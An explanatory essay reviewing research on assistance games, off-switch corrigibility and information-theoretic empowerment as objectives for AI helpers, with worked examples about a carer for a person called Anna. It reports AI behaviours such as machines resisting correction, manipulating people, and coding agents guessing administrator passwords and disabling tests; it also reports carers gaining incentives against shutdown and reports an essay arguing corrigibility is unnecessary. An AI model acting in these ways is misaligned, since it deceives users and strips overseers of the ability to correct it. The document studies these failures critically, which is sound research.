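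The researchers also tested a standard learning method in a small grid world. Two simulated people each demonstrated a route, and the machine then acted on the combined evidence. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the first person's goals overlapped with theirs, but when the first wanted something quite different, the best route the researchers found for the second was misleading.

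Making people live with the choices they make while teaching the machine helps in some cases, because someone who pretends to love curry then has to eat it. But Anna exaggerates by choosing soup, her real favourite, so she loses nothing. A carer that expects exaggeration might discount her reports, but it would then discount her honest reports too.

### Can a better game restore deference?

Defenders of assistance games can improve the human model. Suppose Anna answers wrongly 1% of the time in the morning and 10% of the time in the evening, when she is tired. A carer that knows only the average, 5.5%, and is 99% sure about the bed will override her, because waiting is worth 9.34 and acting is worth 9.7. A carer that knows the pattern can ask her in the morning, when waiting is worth 9.80. If the delay does no harm, a better model of her mistakes restores her veto. But a manipulative carer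 would use the same knowledge to approach her in the evening. The machine in Carey and Everitt's example manipulates people because its model of them is so detailed.

Widening the prior helps with errors that the designer didn't foresee. Suppose the carer assigns a 1% probability to its whole picture of Anna being wrong. The chance that she objects strongly to the move is 0.1% if the picture is right and 90% if it is wrong. A strong objection then raises the probability that the picture is wrong to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.00099), or about 90%, and the carer should stop. If the carer had started at zero, no objection could have raised it. Covering every important way of being wrong is hard. Carey argues that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, and that any shortcuts would themselves have to be free of serious errors.

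A machine that is more uncertain than the evidence supports is also less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

Some defenders of assistance games would accept imperfect deference. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that small changes to the off-switch game can make a machine resist correction, for instance if the game repeats or giving feedback is burdensome for the human. But it also describes nearly corrigible behaviour that may still prevent the worst outcomes, and suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. A comment on the work adds that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, which is fair, but an off switch is most useful when the rest of the system has been implemented wrongly.

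Designers could require deference directly instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy a standard list of five corrigibility conditions in every environment of a certain class. It proposes five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task. With this ordering, the machine defers even in the off-switch game with private information, where a machine in an assistance game may not. Like Balogh's veto, the ordering prevents the task from outweighing the protections. It also means the machine will sometimes defer when Anna is wrong.

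Carey and Everitt propose maximising reward subject to three constraints. The machine must obey a request to shut down, keep the person vigilant, and be *cautious*, meaning that switching it off must never leave her worse off on average. Caution stops the machine from making itself indispensable, since Anna could hardly switch off a carer she couldn't live without. These constraints would still allow a machine to cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, provided they were better off overall.

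Vigilance and caution also depend on the person's true values. A designer who could write those down would have much less need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt suggest that penalties favouring actions with small or reversible effects may be a workable substitute for caution. The carer could apply such a penalty without knowing whether Anna wants sherry or tea, as long as it could tell which actions would keep both available to her.

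## How can one agent be trained to increase another's power to act?

A penalty for closing off Anna's options only restrains a carer that has some other goal. Several researchers have instead rewarded the carer directly for increasing Anna's power to act, meaning what she can bring about. Most of them measure this power with *empowerment*, a quantity from information theory.

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure of that name for individual animals and robots. They wanted one score that would suit any creature, instead of a new score for every task. More sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, higher rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. In the board game Othello, players had found that whoever has more moves is usually better off. Klyubin and colleagues argue that all of these increase the potential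 for control.

### Measuring influence in bits

Counting someone's actions doesn't measure their control, because several actions may have the same result and the result of a single action may vary. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat an action as a message sent to the future. Suppose Anna goes through one of several doors, and an observer who sees only where she ends up tries to work out which door she chose. *Mutual information* is how much the observer learns about her choice, on average, from her location. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers.

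The amount depends on how Anna chooses. If she always takes the same door, the observer knows her choice in advance and learns nothing. *Channel capacity* is the most mutual information that any way of choosing could produce. An agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its actions to what follows:

empowerment = max I(actions; later state),

where I is the mutual information and the maximum covers every way of choosing the actions. The actions can be a sequence of several steps. In the original definition, the later state is what the agent's own sensors register, so influence that the agent can never perceive doesn't count.

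If four doors open reliably onto four different rooms, Anna's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four lead to the same room, an observer who sees where she ends up can't tell which door she chose, so her empowerment is 0 bits even though she still has four doors. Now suppose two doors lead to two different rooms, and each door sticks a tenth of the time and leaves her in the hall. Nine times in ten, the observer gains 1 bit by learning which door she chose. Otherwise the observer learns nothing, so her empowerment is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 bits.

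If she has time for two attempts, she can try the same door again. Both attempts fail one time in a hundred, so her empowerment over two steps is 0.99 bits. Her empowerment also depends on how the doors fail. If a door took her into the wrong room a tenth of the time instead of leaving her in the hall, the observer could never be sure which door she had chosen, and her one-step empowerment would be only 0.53 bits.

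This measure gives a different answer from welfare maximization when the carer could take over. Suppose Anna can walk to the kitchen for either sherry or tea, and gets the drink she chose 90 times in 100 and no drink otherwise. She again has 0.9 bits. If the carer chooses the drink for her, she has 0 bits, however reliably the carer brings it, so the carer scores nothing. The carer also gains nothing by persuading her to like tea, since the capacity is the same whichever drink she prefers. If the carer brings whichever drink she asks for and succeeds 99 times in 100, she has 0.99 bits. The carer therefore scores slightly more by fetching the drink she asks for than by letting her walk, because her influence through a carer counts as much as the influence she has by acting herself.

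The formula contains no goals, so a carer can use it without knowing what Anna wants. But a high score doesn't guarantee that she gets it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes two interfaces whose outcomes each carry 0.9 bits of information about a person's goal. She reaches her goal 90% of the time with one interface but never with the other, which swaps the two results.

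### What a person could do and what she does

Channel capacity measures what Anna could do with her four doors. Suppose she goes to the garden 97 times in 100 and to each of the other three rooms once. The mutual information between her choice and her location is then only 0.24 bits. This mutual information, measured under her actual behaviour, is her *effective empowerment*.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to explain the difference between potential and effective empowerment. A hiker on a mountain peak could walk down in any direction, and this capacity gives them high *potential empowerment*. A hiker who actually takes different trails down has high *effective empowerment*. Ji and colleagues call the first "being in control" and the second "actively exerting control". Potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment that any behaviour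 could achieve from the same starting point.

Effective empowerment is usually more practical for a carer to use than the capacity, because the carer only has to observe what a person does and what happens next. Calculating the capacity requires a search through everything the person might do, which quickly becomes impossible in a large world. But Anna's fondness for the garden lowers her effective empowerment, so a carer could raise it by unsettling her habits.

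### From an agent's own power to someone else's

An agent that maximises its own empowerment seeks power for itself, which is close to the opposite of care. The first step towards using empowerment for assistance came in 2016, when Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton designed computer-controlled companions for a human player in video games. According to *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), the companion's objective *coupled* the player's empowerment, the companion's own, and the influence of the companion's actions on the player.

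That third term rewards the companion for being able to affect the player, which is an odd goal for a carer. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) reversed its direction, so the robot scores higher when the human's actions influence it more. A robot that ignores Anna would score zero on this term, and one that responds differently to each of four requests would score up to 2 bits.

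The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. Salge and Polani replace each law with a quantity to maximise. Maximising the human's empowerment gives the robot a reason to protect her, since injury usually reduces what she can do and death reduces it to zero. Maximising her influence over the robot gives it a reason to respond to her, and maximising its own empowerment gives it a reason to stay in working order. The robot doesn't need to understand the word "harm", or any human language, to pursue these aims.

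Salge and Polani demonstrated the idea only in small proof-of-principle scenarios. A robot with all three aims also needs a rule for weighing them, so its designers again have to choose weights. The later assistants avoid part of this problem by leaving out the robot's own empowerment.

### Clearing a path without knowing where it leads

Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, Assistance via Empowerment, and tested it with real people. They add the person's empowerment to whatever reward the assistant already has:

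total = original reward + c × the person's estimated empowerment.

The original reward covers things like avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the person's empowerment counts. In the paper's introductory example, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal guesses wrong and opens B. A robot that increases her empowerment opens both B and C, which gives her two distinct destinations, or 1 bit of empowerment. Opening A or D would add nothing, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

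In a small grid world, the assistant estimates empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves from the current position. It counts the different arrangements of the person and the movable blocks that result, and takes the logarithm of that number. It then learns to make moves that lead to higher estimates.

In the test, blocks trapped a simulated person who couldn't move them. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with one that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table shows how often the person reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in the successful trials.

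| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every square as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster when the assistant knew the right candidate goals. When it didn't, it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither did anything further. The empowerment assistant never got stuck this way, but with it the person took nearly twice as many steps from the centre as with the best goal inference. The comparison is a little unfair to assistance games, because the simulated person walked greedily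 towards the goal. In an assistance game, the person would have a reason to signal that the block was in the wrong place.

Counting distinct states doesn't work when positions vary continuously, so for their study with people, Du and colleagues replaced the count with a measure that takes less computation. The assistant simulates ten random sequences of actions and treats a wider spread of final positions as more empowerment. They call this a proxy because it measures variety without checking how much of it the person's actions control.

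Twenty people used this version in Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could change the player's commands. It received the lander's position and speed and the player's last 20 actions, but not the location of the flags. Each person played 50 games with a copilot trained with the empowerment bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without.

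The copilot had learned to slow and steady the lander, which made it easier to steer. Participants agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 out of 7, against 5.55). They also tended to feel more in control (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

Both copilots also received a reward for landing at the flags, so the study shows that an empowerment bonus can improve an assistant that already has a task, but not that empowerment alone is enough. The bonus was small, with c = 0.001. When Du and colleagues made it too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the player couldn't land.

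### Giving another agent more states to reach

The assistant in the grid world needed a simulator in which it could try out a person's possible moves, which a carer in a real house doesn't have. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, designed helpers that can learn from observation instead. A "leader" agent pursues a goal, and a second agent earns reward only for increasing the leader's *choice*. They measure choice in three ways:

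- *discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps;
- *entropic choice* is the uncertainty, in bits, about where the leader will be after n steps;
- *immediate choice* is the uncertainty about the leader's very next action.

The argument is that keeping options open is useful for most goals, so a helper that doesn't know the leader's goal does best to keep many states within the leader's reach. How much choice the leader has is measured with the helper's own actions held fixed. Otherwise the helper could raise its score by moving unpredictably.

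Entropic choice is close to effective empowerment, but it also counts uncertainty that comes from chance. If Anna uses the two doors equally often and each sticks a tenth of the time, she ends up in each room 45% of the time and in the hall 10% of the time, so the uncertainty about her location is 1.37 bits. Her choice accounts for 0.9 bits of this, and the sticking doors account for the other 0.47. A helper that maximises entropic choice would be rewarded for both. The two measures agree if each action has a certain outcome.

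In the simplest experiment, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there, and the leader walked through to collect an apple. In another layout, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. The far-sighted helper kept out of the way, but a short-sighted one blocked the leader from reaching the apple it wanted, because a dead end offers few places to go. With too short a horizon, the objective therefore gave the helper an incentive to control the leader.

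Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice for two larger games because it is much easier to compute. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. The helper got no reward for apples, but the leader learned to collect about as many with it as with a partner trained on the leader's own reward. In the other, three helpers learned to protect a leader from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than they did when the helpers were trained on the leader's reward. The researchers suggest this is because the leader's choice changes at every moment, while a reward for avoiding capture gives the helpers something to learn from only when a capture happens.

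These leaders were simple programs, and the researchers fixed their behaviour before training the helpers. In the two larger games they also calculated choice directly from the leader's policy. A carer would have to estimate Anna's policy from what she does.

### Learning what a person's actions change

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) makes effective empowerment the whole objective and introduces a way to estimate it in larger worlds. At each future step, the assistant's objective counts the mutual information between the person's action and a state some random time later. The assistant tries to maximise the sum of these terms, with later steps counting for less. Because the sum includes future steps, the assistant is rewarded for doing something now, such as moving an obstacle, that will give the person more influence afterwards.

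The method compares two predictions of where things will end up. One uses the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action, while the other leaves out the person's action. If including the person's action improves the prediction a lot, that action mattered. If Anna uses her four reliable doors equally often, the predicted probability that she will be in the garden is 25% before she chooses a door and 100% after she chooses the garden door. The ratio is 4, and log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all the doors lead to the same room, the two predictions are equal, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

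Predicting every possible future would be impractical, so the assistant learns to summarize each situation as a list of numbers, called a *representation*. It learns one for the situation with the person's action, one for the situation without it, and one for each possible future state. Training makes the first two similar to the representations of states that followed and dissimilar to those of states taken from other moments. These similarities give the two predictions the method needs, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The assistant repeatedly acts alongside the person, updates the representations, and uses the estimated bits as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

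Myers and colleagues tested the new method on Du and colleagues' grid with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, it eventually performed about as well as Assistance via Empowerment, though it took longer to learn. With more blocks, it was clearly better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

They also used Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two players prepare dishes in an awkwardly laid-out kitchen. A program trained to imitate other players took the place of the human cook. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points with the new assistant, 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward, 5 with Assistance via Empowerment, and 69 with one that moved at random. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0, 5.7 and 6.0, in the same order. The random assistant's 69 points suggest that the simulated cook could do much of the work alone and that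 some of the trained assistants mostly hindered it.

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the new assistant learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot before adding another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. It did this because its reward depended on making the cook's last action matter. A helper trained to finish a soup as soon as possible might have filled the second pot first.

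Myers and colleagues also asked when greater effective empowerment must help someone get what they want. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a person's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of their effective empowerment. Quadrupling effective empowerment therefore doubles the guaranteed minimum reward. The theorem assumes that the person could eventually reach every state and is equally likely to have any of them as a goal, so Anna would have to be as likely to want to be in the cupboard under the stairs as in her armchair.

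Ji and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later proved a similar guarantee for potential empowerment. Suppose each of four rooms has a random reward with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Anna learns the rewards and then picks the best room she can reach. On average, she gets about 2.06 if her four doors lead to different rooms and 0 if they all lead to the same one. In the first case she has 2 bits of empowerment, for which the theorem guarantees an average of at least 0.69. The guarantee is loose, and a state with more empowerment than another can still be a worse place to start. The guarantee fails if people care much more about some states than others, as Anna does.

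### Typing only what the person would have typed

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) introduces Empower, a method for applying effective empowerment to language models that help people write computer programs.

Empower is a training method meant to address a common complaint about coding assistants. The assistant suggests a long block of code, and the programmer accepts it but then has to find and repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. A good assistant would write the routine parts and stop when it reached something the programmer should decide. It could also ask questions, but that interrupts people. The method is meant to teach the assistant where to stop, using only existing text, without ratings or records of which suggestions people accepted.

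The training examples come from finished programs. For each program, the method

1. cuts the text at a random point and keeps everything before the cut as the situation the assistant will see;
2. asks a language model how likely each following *token* was, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or a bracket;
3. multiplies these probabilities together, one token after another, for as long as the product stays above a threshold;
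4. trains the assistant to write exactly that stretch of text and then stop.

Suppose the next five tokens had probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.30. Their product is 0.89 after four tokens and 0.27 after five. In the main simulated experiments the threshold was about 0.80, so the assistant would learn to write the first four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. The first four might complete the opening line of a loop, while the fifth begins the body of the loop.

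In terms of empowerment, typing a predictable token gives a person little influence, because the mutual information between a token and the text that follows can't be larger than the uncertainty about the token itself. If four different tokens are equally likely to come next, that uncertainty is 2 bits, as with Anna's four doors. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, it is only 0.08 bits. The assistant can therefore type a predictable token for the programmer without taking away much of their influence, and this brings them sooner to a point where the next token is hard to predict. The assistant then stops, as if it had walked Anna along the corridor to the doors and let her choose one.

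This is a rough approximation, as Ellis and colleagues acknowledge. The method estimates how uncertain the programmer's choice was from the probability of the one token the programmer happened to write. It also gives only an upper limit on empowerment. If two names for a variable are equally likely, choosing between them counts for up to 1 bit, although the program will run the same way with either. The trained assistant imitates stretches of text that the threshold has selected, and never calculates anyone's empowerment or plans to increase it.

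The model that estimates predictability is given only the code so far, not the problem the programmer is solving. It may therefore assign a low probability to a line that the problem statement makes obvious to the programmer. The assistant would then stop too early, and the programmer would have to type more, but this is less harmful than continuing past a real decision.

### Results with simulated and real programmers

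Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant on text written by another language model, though they describe it as written by "the human". They had the model attempt 4,138 problems from the programming site Codeforces. The same model then played the programmer in the tests, so the assistant had learned from its partner's own writing. The researchers kept incorrect solutions in the data, so the assistant was learning what its partner would write, whether or not it was correct.

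The evaluation used 554 competitive programming problems. In each round, the assistant suggested code. The simulated programmer accepted or rejected it, then wrote up to ten tokens of its own or declared the program finished. Each problem allowed at most 50 rounds. The table gives the share of programs that passed every test, first with Empower and then with the best of the other assistants. The other assistants included the same models without training, and models trained to write stretches of code of fixed or random length.

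| Assistant | Programmer played by Gemma-3-27B | Programmer played by Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% against 7.0% | 28.2% against 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% against 10.1% | 21.8% against 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% against 10.1% | 24.9% against 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six comparisons with other ways of training an assistant. Each figure has a standard error of one to two percentage points, so the small gap for Qwen3-8B with the Llama programmer could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the others. No comparison included the simulated programmer working alone, so the results don't measure how much the programmer gained from having an assistant.

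Acceptance rate would have been a poor training target here. When Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer, it accepted 54% of the suggestions from the untrained Llama assistant limited to ten tokens and 32% of those from the Empower version. But it solved 15.6% of the problems with the untrained assistant and 28.2% with the Empower version. Short suggestions are easy to accept but may contribute little.

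Ellis and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that accounts for the programmer's effort. A wrong program scores 0. A correct one starts at 1 and loses a little for every token the programmer had to read or write, with writing counting five times as much as reading. If the programmer had to read 500 tokens and write 200, a correct program would score 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 0.86. Empower had the highest average on this score in all six comparisons too.

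Eighteen people then each tried two assistants on one of two Python problems. One assistant was the trained model, and the other was the same small Llama model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. One problem simulated a player walking around a grid with lava, and the other simulated a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants spent 25 minutes on the problem alone, then 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

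| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use the Empower assistant, and 17 said they had to delete less of its work. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Based on the averages in the table, Empower showed each person about 9,000 characters of suggested code, while the other assistant showed about 27,000. People accepted slightly fewer suggestions from Empower, roughly 17 compared with 21.

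For the study with real people, the researchers chose a much looser threshold after a pilot. A stretch of text could contain up to 4 bits of surprise, compared with 0.32 bits in the simulations. Four bits is as much as two successive choices among four equally likely doors. Some of the surprise came from the judging model not knowing the problem, but the assistant that people liked had still learned to write much more than what was strictly obvious. The theory doesn't determine the right threshold, so the designer has to decide how much of the programmer's influence the assistant may use up.

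### Skill, stopping and influence

Since that study, many coding assistants have begun to work through whole tasks on their own, so the decision to stop comes after dozens of actions rather than after a line of code. Ellis and colleagues tested their method only on competitive programming, but they expect that it could extend to such agents, which would take an action automatically when the user would predictably have taken it.

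*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) shows why this would be useful. It covers 19,371 runs by current coding agents, some of which met obstacles that required outside help. In 98.6% of the runs with such obstacles, the agents gathered enough evidence to recognise them, but in about a third they carried on until their budget ran out. Some guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. When the researchers gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, the share that ran out of budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. This fix involves no empowerment objective, but it suggests that an agent trained to complete tasks won't reliably learn to hand over control, and that designers may get much of the benefit just by giving it a way to do so.

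Handing back a decision helps only if the person can still make it. Ellis and colleagues' participants worked alone first and with the assistants afterwards, so the study can't show whether they had become better or worse at programming without help. Du and colleagues likewise measured how well people landed with a copilot, but not how well they landed after it was removed. A pilot who relies on the copilot might have more control in each game but gradually lose the skill to land alone. Testing pilots again without the copilot would show whether this happens.

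The experiments also provide little evidence about manipulation, because most of the simulated people couldn't be manipulated. The leaders had frozen policies and the imitation cook had no opinions to change. The two studies with real people measured preference and performance. Preference is weak evidence about manipulation, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values. The tests also left out most bystanders. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that earlier work on assistance without known goals either paired one assistant with one simulated user or treated everyone else as an opponent.

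Empower does have one protection, because it trains the assistant on programs that already exist. The assistant can't earn a better score by changing what the programmer wants to write, whereas a model trained on users' ratings can, as the one that encouraged gullible users did. The protection would weaken if developers collected the next round of programs from people who already used the assistant. The assistant's earlier suggestions would have shaped what those people wrote, and the method would treat the result as what they would predictably have written anyway.

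## How can maximizing a person's empowerment go wrong?

Unlike Empower, which learns from finished programs, a carer that is rewarded for Anna's empowerment as it acts can rearrange her house, change her habits and obstruct her neighbours. Several of the resulting problems follow from the formula alone, others have appeared in experiments, and a few are still conjectures.

### Outcomes she doesn't want or can't find

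Empowerment doesn't depend on whether Anna wants any of the outcomes she can bring about. Suppose the carer has time for only one job. It could move the sherry to a low shelf, so that Anna can choose between sherry and water without help, which adds 1 bit. Or it could give her a panel of eight buttons that each light a lamp of a different colour, which adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A carer that maximizes her empowerment installs the lamps and leaves the sherry out of reach, even if she would rather have the sherry.

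Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, defends empowerment as a goal for advanced AI but notes a related problem. If empowerment is measured only by a person's influence over what they sense, a mirror provides a lot of it, because every movement changes the image. He proposes measuring influence over the state of the world instead. This solves the mirror problem, but the lamps would still count because they are part of the world.

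One reader's reply to the essay gives a more extreme example. The carer puts a person in front of a box that encrypts their actions and lets the encrypted result decide the fate of the universe. If the box has four buttons and Anna presses ten times, there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, about a million, and each leads to a different future. She has 20 bits of empowerment but doesn't know which sequence leads to the future she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' swapped interface has the same fault on a small scale, but a person could learn to undo a swap after one try, whereas a good cipher would prevent them from learning how to undo it.

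Measuring empowerment by channel capacity includes actions a person could take but has no realistic way of working out. Cannell gives the example of a fairly short string of characters that would, if you typed it now, give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Because you could type it, channel capacity counts the money as already yours. He suggests counting only the actions a person could realistically work out. That seems right, but the carer then needs a model of how the person thinks, and much of empowerment's appeal was that it didn't require one.

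### Mistakes and dangers

Channel capacity also assumes that people make the best use of their options. Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that a carer maximizing it would therefore offer as many options as it could. Suppose Anna is 20 times as likely to press the button she wants as any one of the others. With four buttons she presses the right one 20/23 = 87% of the time, but with a hundred only 20/119 = 17%. Her capacity meanwhile rises from 2 bits to 6.6.

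The same carer would have no reason to ask her to confirm an order. Suppose she tells it which of two boxes of old letters to burn, and names the wrong box 10% of the time. If the carer acts only when she gives the same answer twice, and otherwise starts again, the wrong box burns in 0.01/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2%, of cases. But she can already determine which box burns by what she says, so confirmation adds nothing to her capacity. Heitzig and Potham point out that the carer obeys at once if later results count for less, as in Myers and colleagues' version. They expect it to ignore social norms too, since the formula doesn't include what people expect of each other.

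A dangerous option adds as much to a person's empowerment as a safe one. If Anna has three drinks within reach, her empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and adding a poisoned glass raises it to 2 bits. Adding an action can never lower channel capacity, because capacity is the maximum over all ways of choosing among the actions, including those that never use the new one. Salge and Polani's argument that death reduces empowerment to zero helps only if the carer also counts Anna's empowerment on later days and thinks she might drink the poison.

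Suppose the carer counts her empowerment in bits once a day for a year, with the same small risk each day. Leaving the poison out gives her 2 bits a day for as long as she lives, and removing it gives her 1.58 bits every day. The carer therefore scores higher by leaving it out unless the chance that she drinks it during the year is above roughly 38%. This follows from the objective by arithmetic, though a designer would presumably notice and add a penalty for poison. Ladders, loans and strong medicines are harder cases because they are both dangerous and useful.

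### Saving options instead of using them

Anna has a ticket that is good for one of four outings on any day this week. Each morning that she still has it, she has five options, the four outings and staying at home, so her empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Once she has used it, she can only stay at home, and her empowerment is 0 bits. The carer scores 2.32 for the week if she goes out on Monday, and 7 × log₂ 5 ≈ 16.3 if she never goes.

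The carer can't lock the front door, because that would remove outings from her options and lower her capacity. But it can tell her every morning that it looks like rain. She could still go out, so her capacity stays high, and the carer gains as long as she stays home. This incentive to manipulate her arises even though the formula has no term for what she wants. Effective empowerment avoids this fault, because an option she never uses adds nothing to it.

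Du and colleagues' copilot had a similar fault. When its empowerment bonus was too large, it hovered instead of landing, because a spacecraft has fewer places to go once it lands. Stephen Zhao, who also replied to Cannell, uses this result to argue that people often want to commit themselves even when doing so reduces their options. His examples are tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree.

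### Power that depends on the carer

Anna has 0.99 bits of empowerment when a carer fetches her drinks, only slightly more than the 0.90 she has when she walks to the kitchen. But a carer can respond to far more requests than she could carry out alone. If it does a different thing for each of 64 requests, she has 6 bits, all of which depend on the carer.

Borrowed power also gives the carer a reason to avoid being switched off. While Anna can still walk to the kitchen, switching the carer off reduces her empowerment by 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09 bits. If years of help have left her unable to manage the walk, she loses all 0.99 bits. If the carer maximizes her future empowerment and expects her to leave it off for good, it therefore has more reason to keep itself running the less she can do without it. The experiments with empowering assistants in the last section didn't include an off switch, so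 they can't show how strong this effect would be.

### Changing what she does and believes

Effective empowerment, which most recent assistants use, can reward the carer for changing how the person behaves. Suppose Anna has four doors, leading to the garden and three rooms, and always goes to the garden. Her effective empowerment is then 0 bits. If the carer locks the garden door and she then visits the three rooms equally often, it rises to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so the carer is rewarded for locking the only door she used.

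The carer could do still better by leaving all four doors open and persuading her to choose between them at random, which would give her 2 bits. Myers and colleagues say that their objective helps a person reach the states they desire, not all states, because it works with the person's current behaviour. That is reasonable while the behaviour stays fixed, but if the carer can influence it, the behaviour becomes another thing to optimize. The incentive to change her behaviour follows from the definition, but whether trained assistants would act on it is conjecture. Myers and colleagues measured their pairs' cooking scores, which could have been high even if the assistant had unsettled the cook's habits.

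A person can be misled without any change in their measured empowerment. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone preparing a comment on the future of a piece of land. An AI assistant might lead them to believe the land is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. They can still write in favour or against, so their capacity is 1 bit before and after the deception. Sharma and colleagues instead define empowerment by whether people see their situation accurately and judge and act by their own values. By that definition, an assistant that replaces the user's value judgements with its own may disempower them, even if its aim is to help.

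Maximizing a person's influence can also limit her openness to the world. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) describes a formal treatment of *plasticity*, how much an agent's observations influence its actions. Abel proved that no agent can have the most empowerment and the most plasticity at once. A carer that maximizes only Anna's influence has no reason to preserve her readiness to learn or change her mind. But the proof concerns only the extremes, so it doesn't show that ordinary help makes anyone less open.

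### Is empowerment almost enough?

In an October 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, Cannell argues that an AI that empowered people would need little else to be safe. The argument rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different long-term goals will seek many of the same means, such as knowledge, health, wealth and allies. An AI that tried to learn human values in detail would make errors, and the errors would grow as people changed. But people will need power whatever they come to value, so the AI can give them that. Cannell expects planning for someone's empowerment to lead to the same actions as planning for their true values once rewards in the distant future count for nearly as much as rewards now.

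On Cannell's view, a selfish AI and an altruistic one could have almost the same design, differing only in whose empowerment they maximize. He cites Franzmeyer and colleagues' door-opening helpers as an early test of this idea. He accepts that an altruistic AI would start by gathering power for itself, just as a selfish one would, so people couldn't tell them apart by their early behavior. He also accepts that if it maximized the empowerment of only a few particular people, it might try to end reproduction. He sees no use for corrigibility if empowerment is the right goal.

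The main objection in the replies is that people want power for the sake of something else. Charlie Steiner compares gradual changes in a person's values to water running downhill, some of it to the neighbourhood pond and some to the ocean, and objects to the ocean because too many rivers lead there. Likewise, an AI that cared only about a person's power would dislike their spending it and would prefer to turn them into someone who wanted power as an end in itself, whether they started out kind or sadistic.

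Cannell answered that such an AI has no reason to change anyone's long-term goals, though it might want to make people more patient, and that making them rich would be easier for it than making them greedy. This answer works only for things the carer can replace. If it can buy Anna a new ticket every day, it loses nothing when she uses one. But it can't replace her time, her health or her one chance to see an old friend, so it still gains by persuading her to wait.

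The first commenter on the essay compared two ways an AI could empower someone. It could gather resources on Monday and hand them over on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing the person into wanting more power, so that they gather the resources themselves from Tuesday on. If both leave the person equally powerful, the formula scores them equally. Cannell's reply about the resources each option takes may explain why the AI would usually choose the first, but then the person is protected only while brainwashing takes more resources than helping.

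A commenter, JenniferRM, asked about someone who decides after five hundred good years that she wants to die. An AI that maximizes her empowerment would never agree. Cannell saw this as a point in the AI's favour because he thinks most people in that position would accept relief from their suffering instead if they could get it. Another reader answered that several countries permit euthanasia. Elsewhere in the discussion, Cannell conceded that his convergence argument doesn't hold for suicidal agents.

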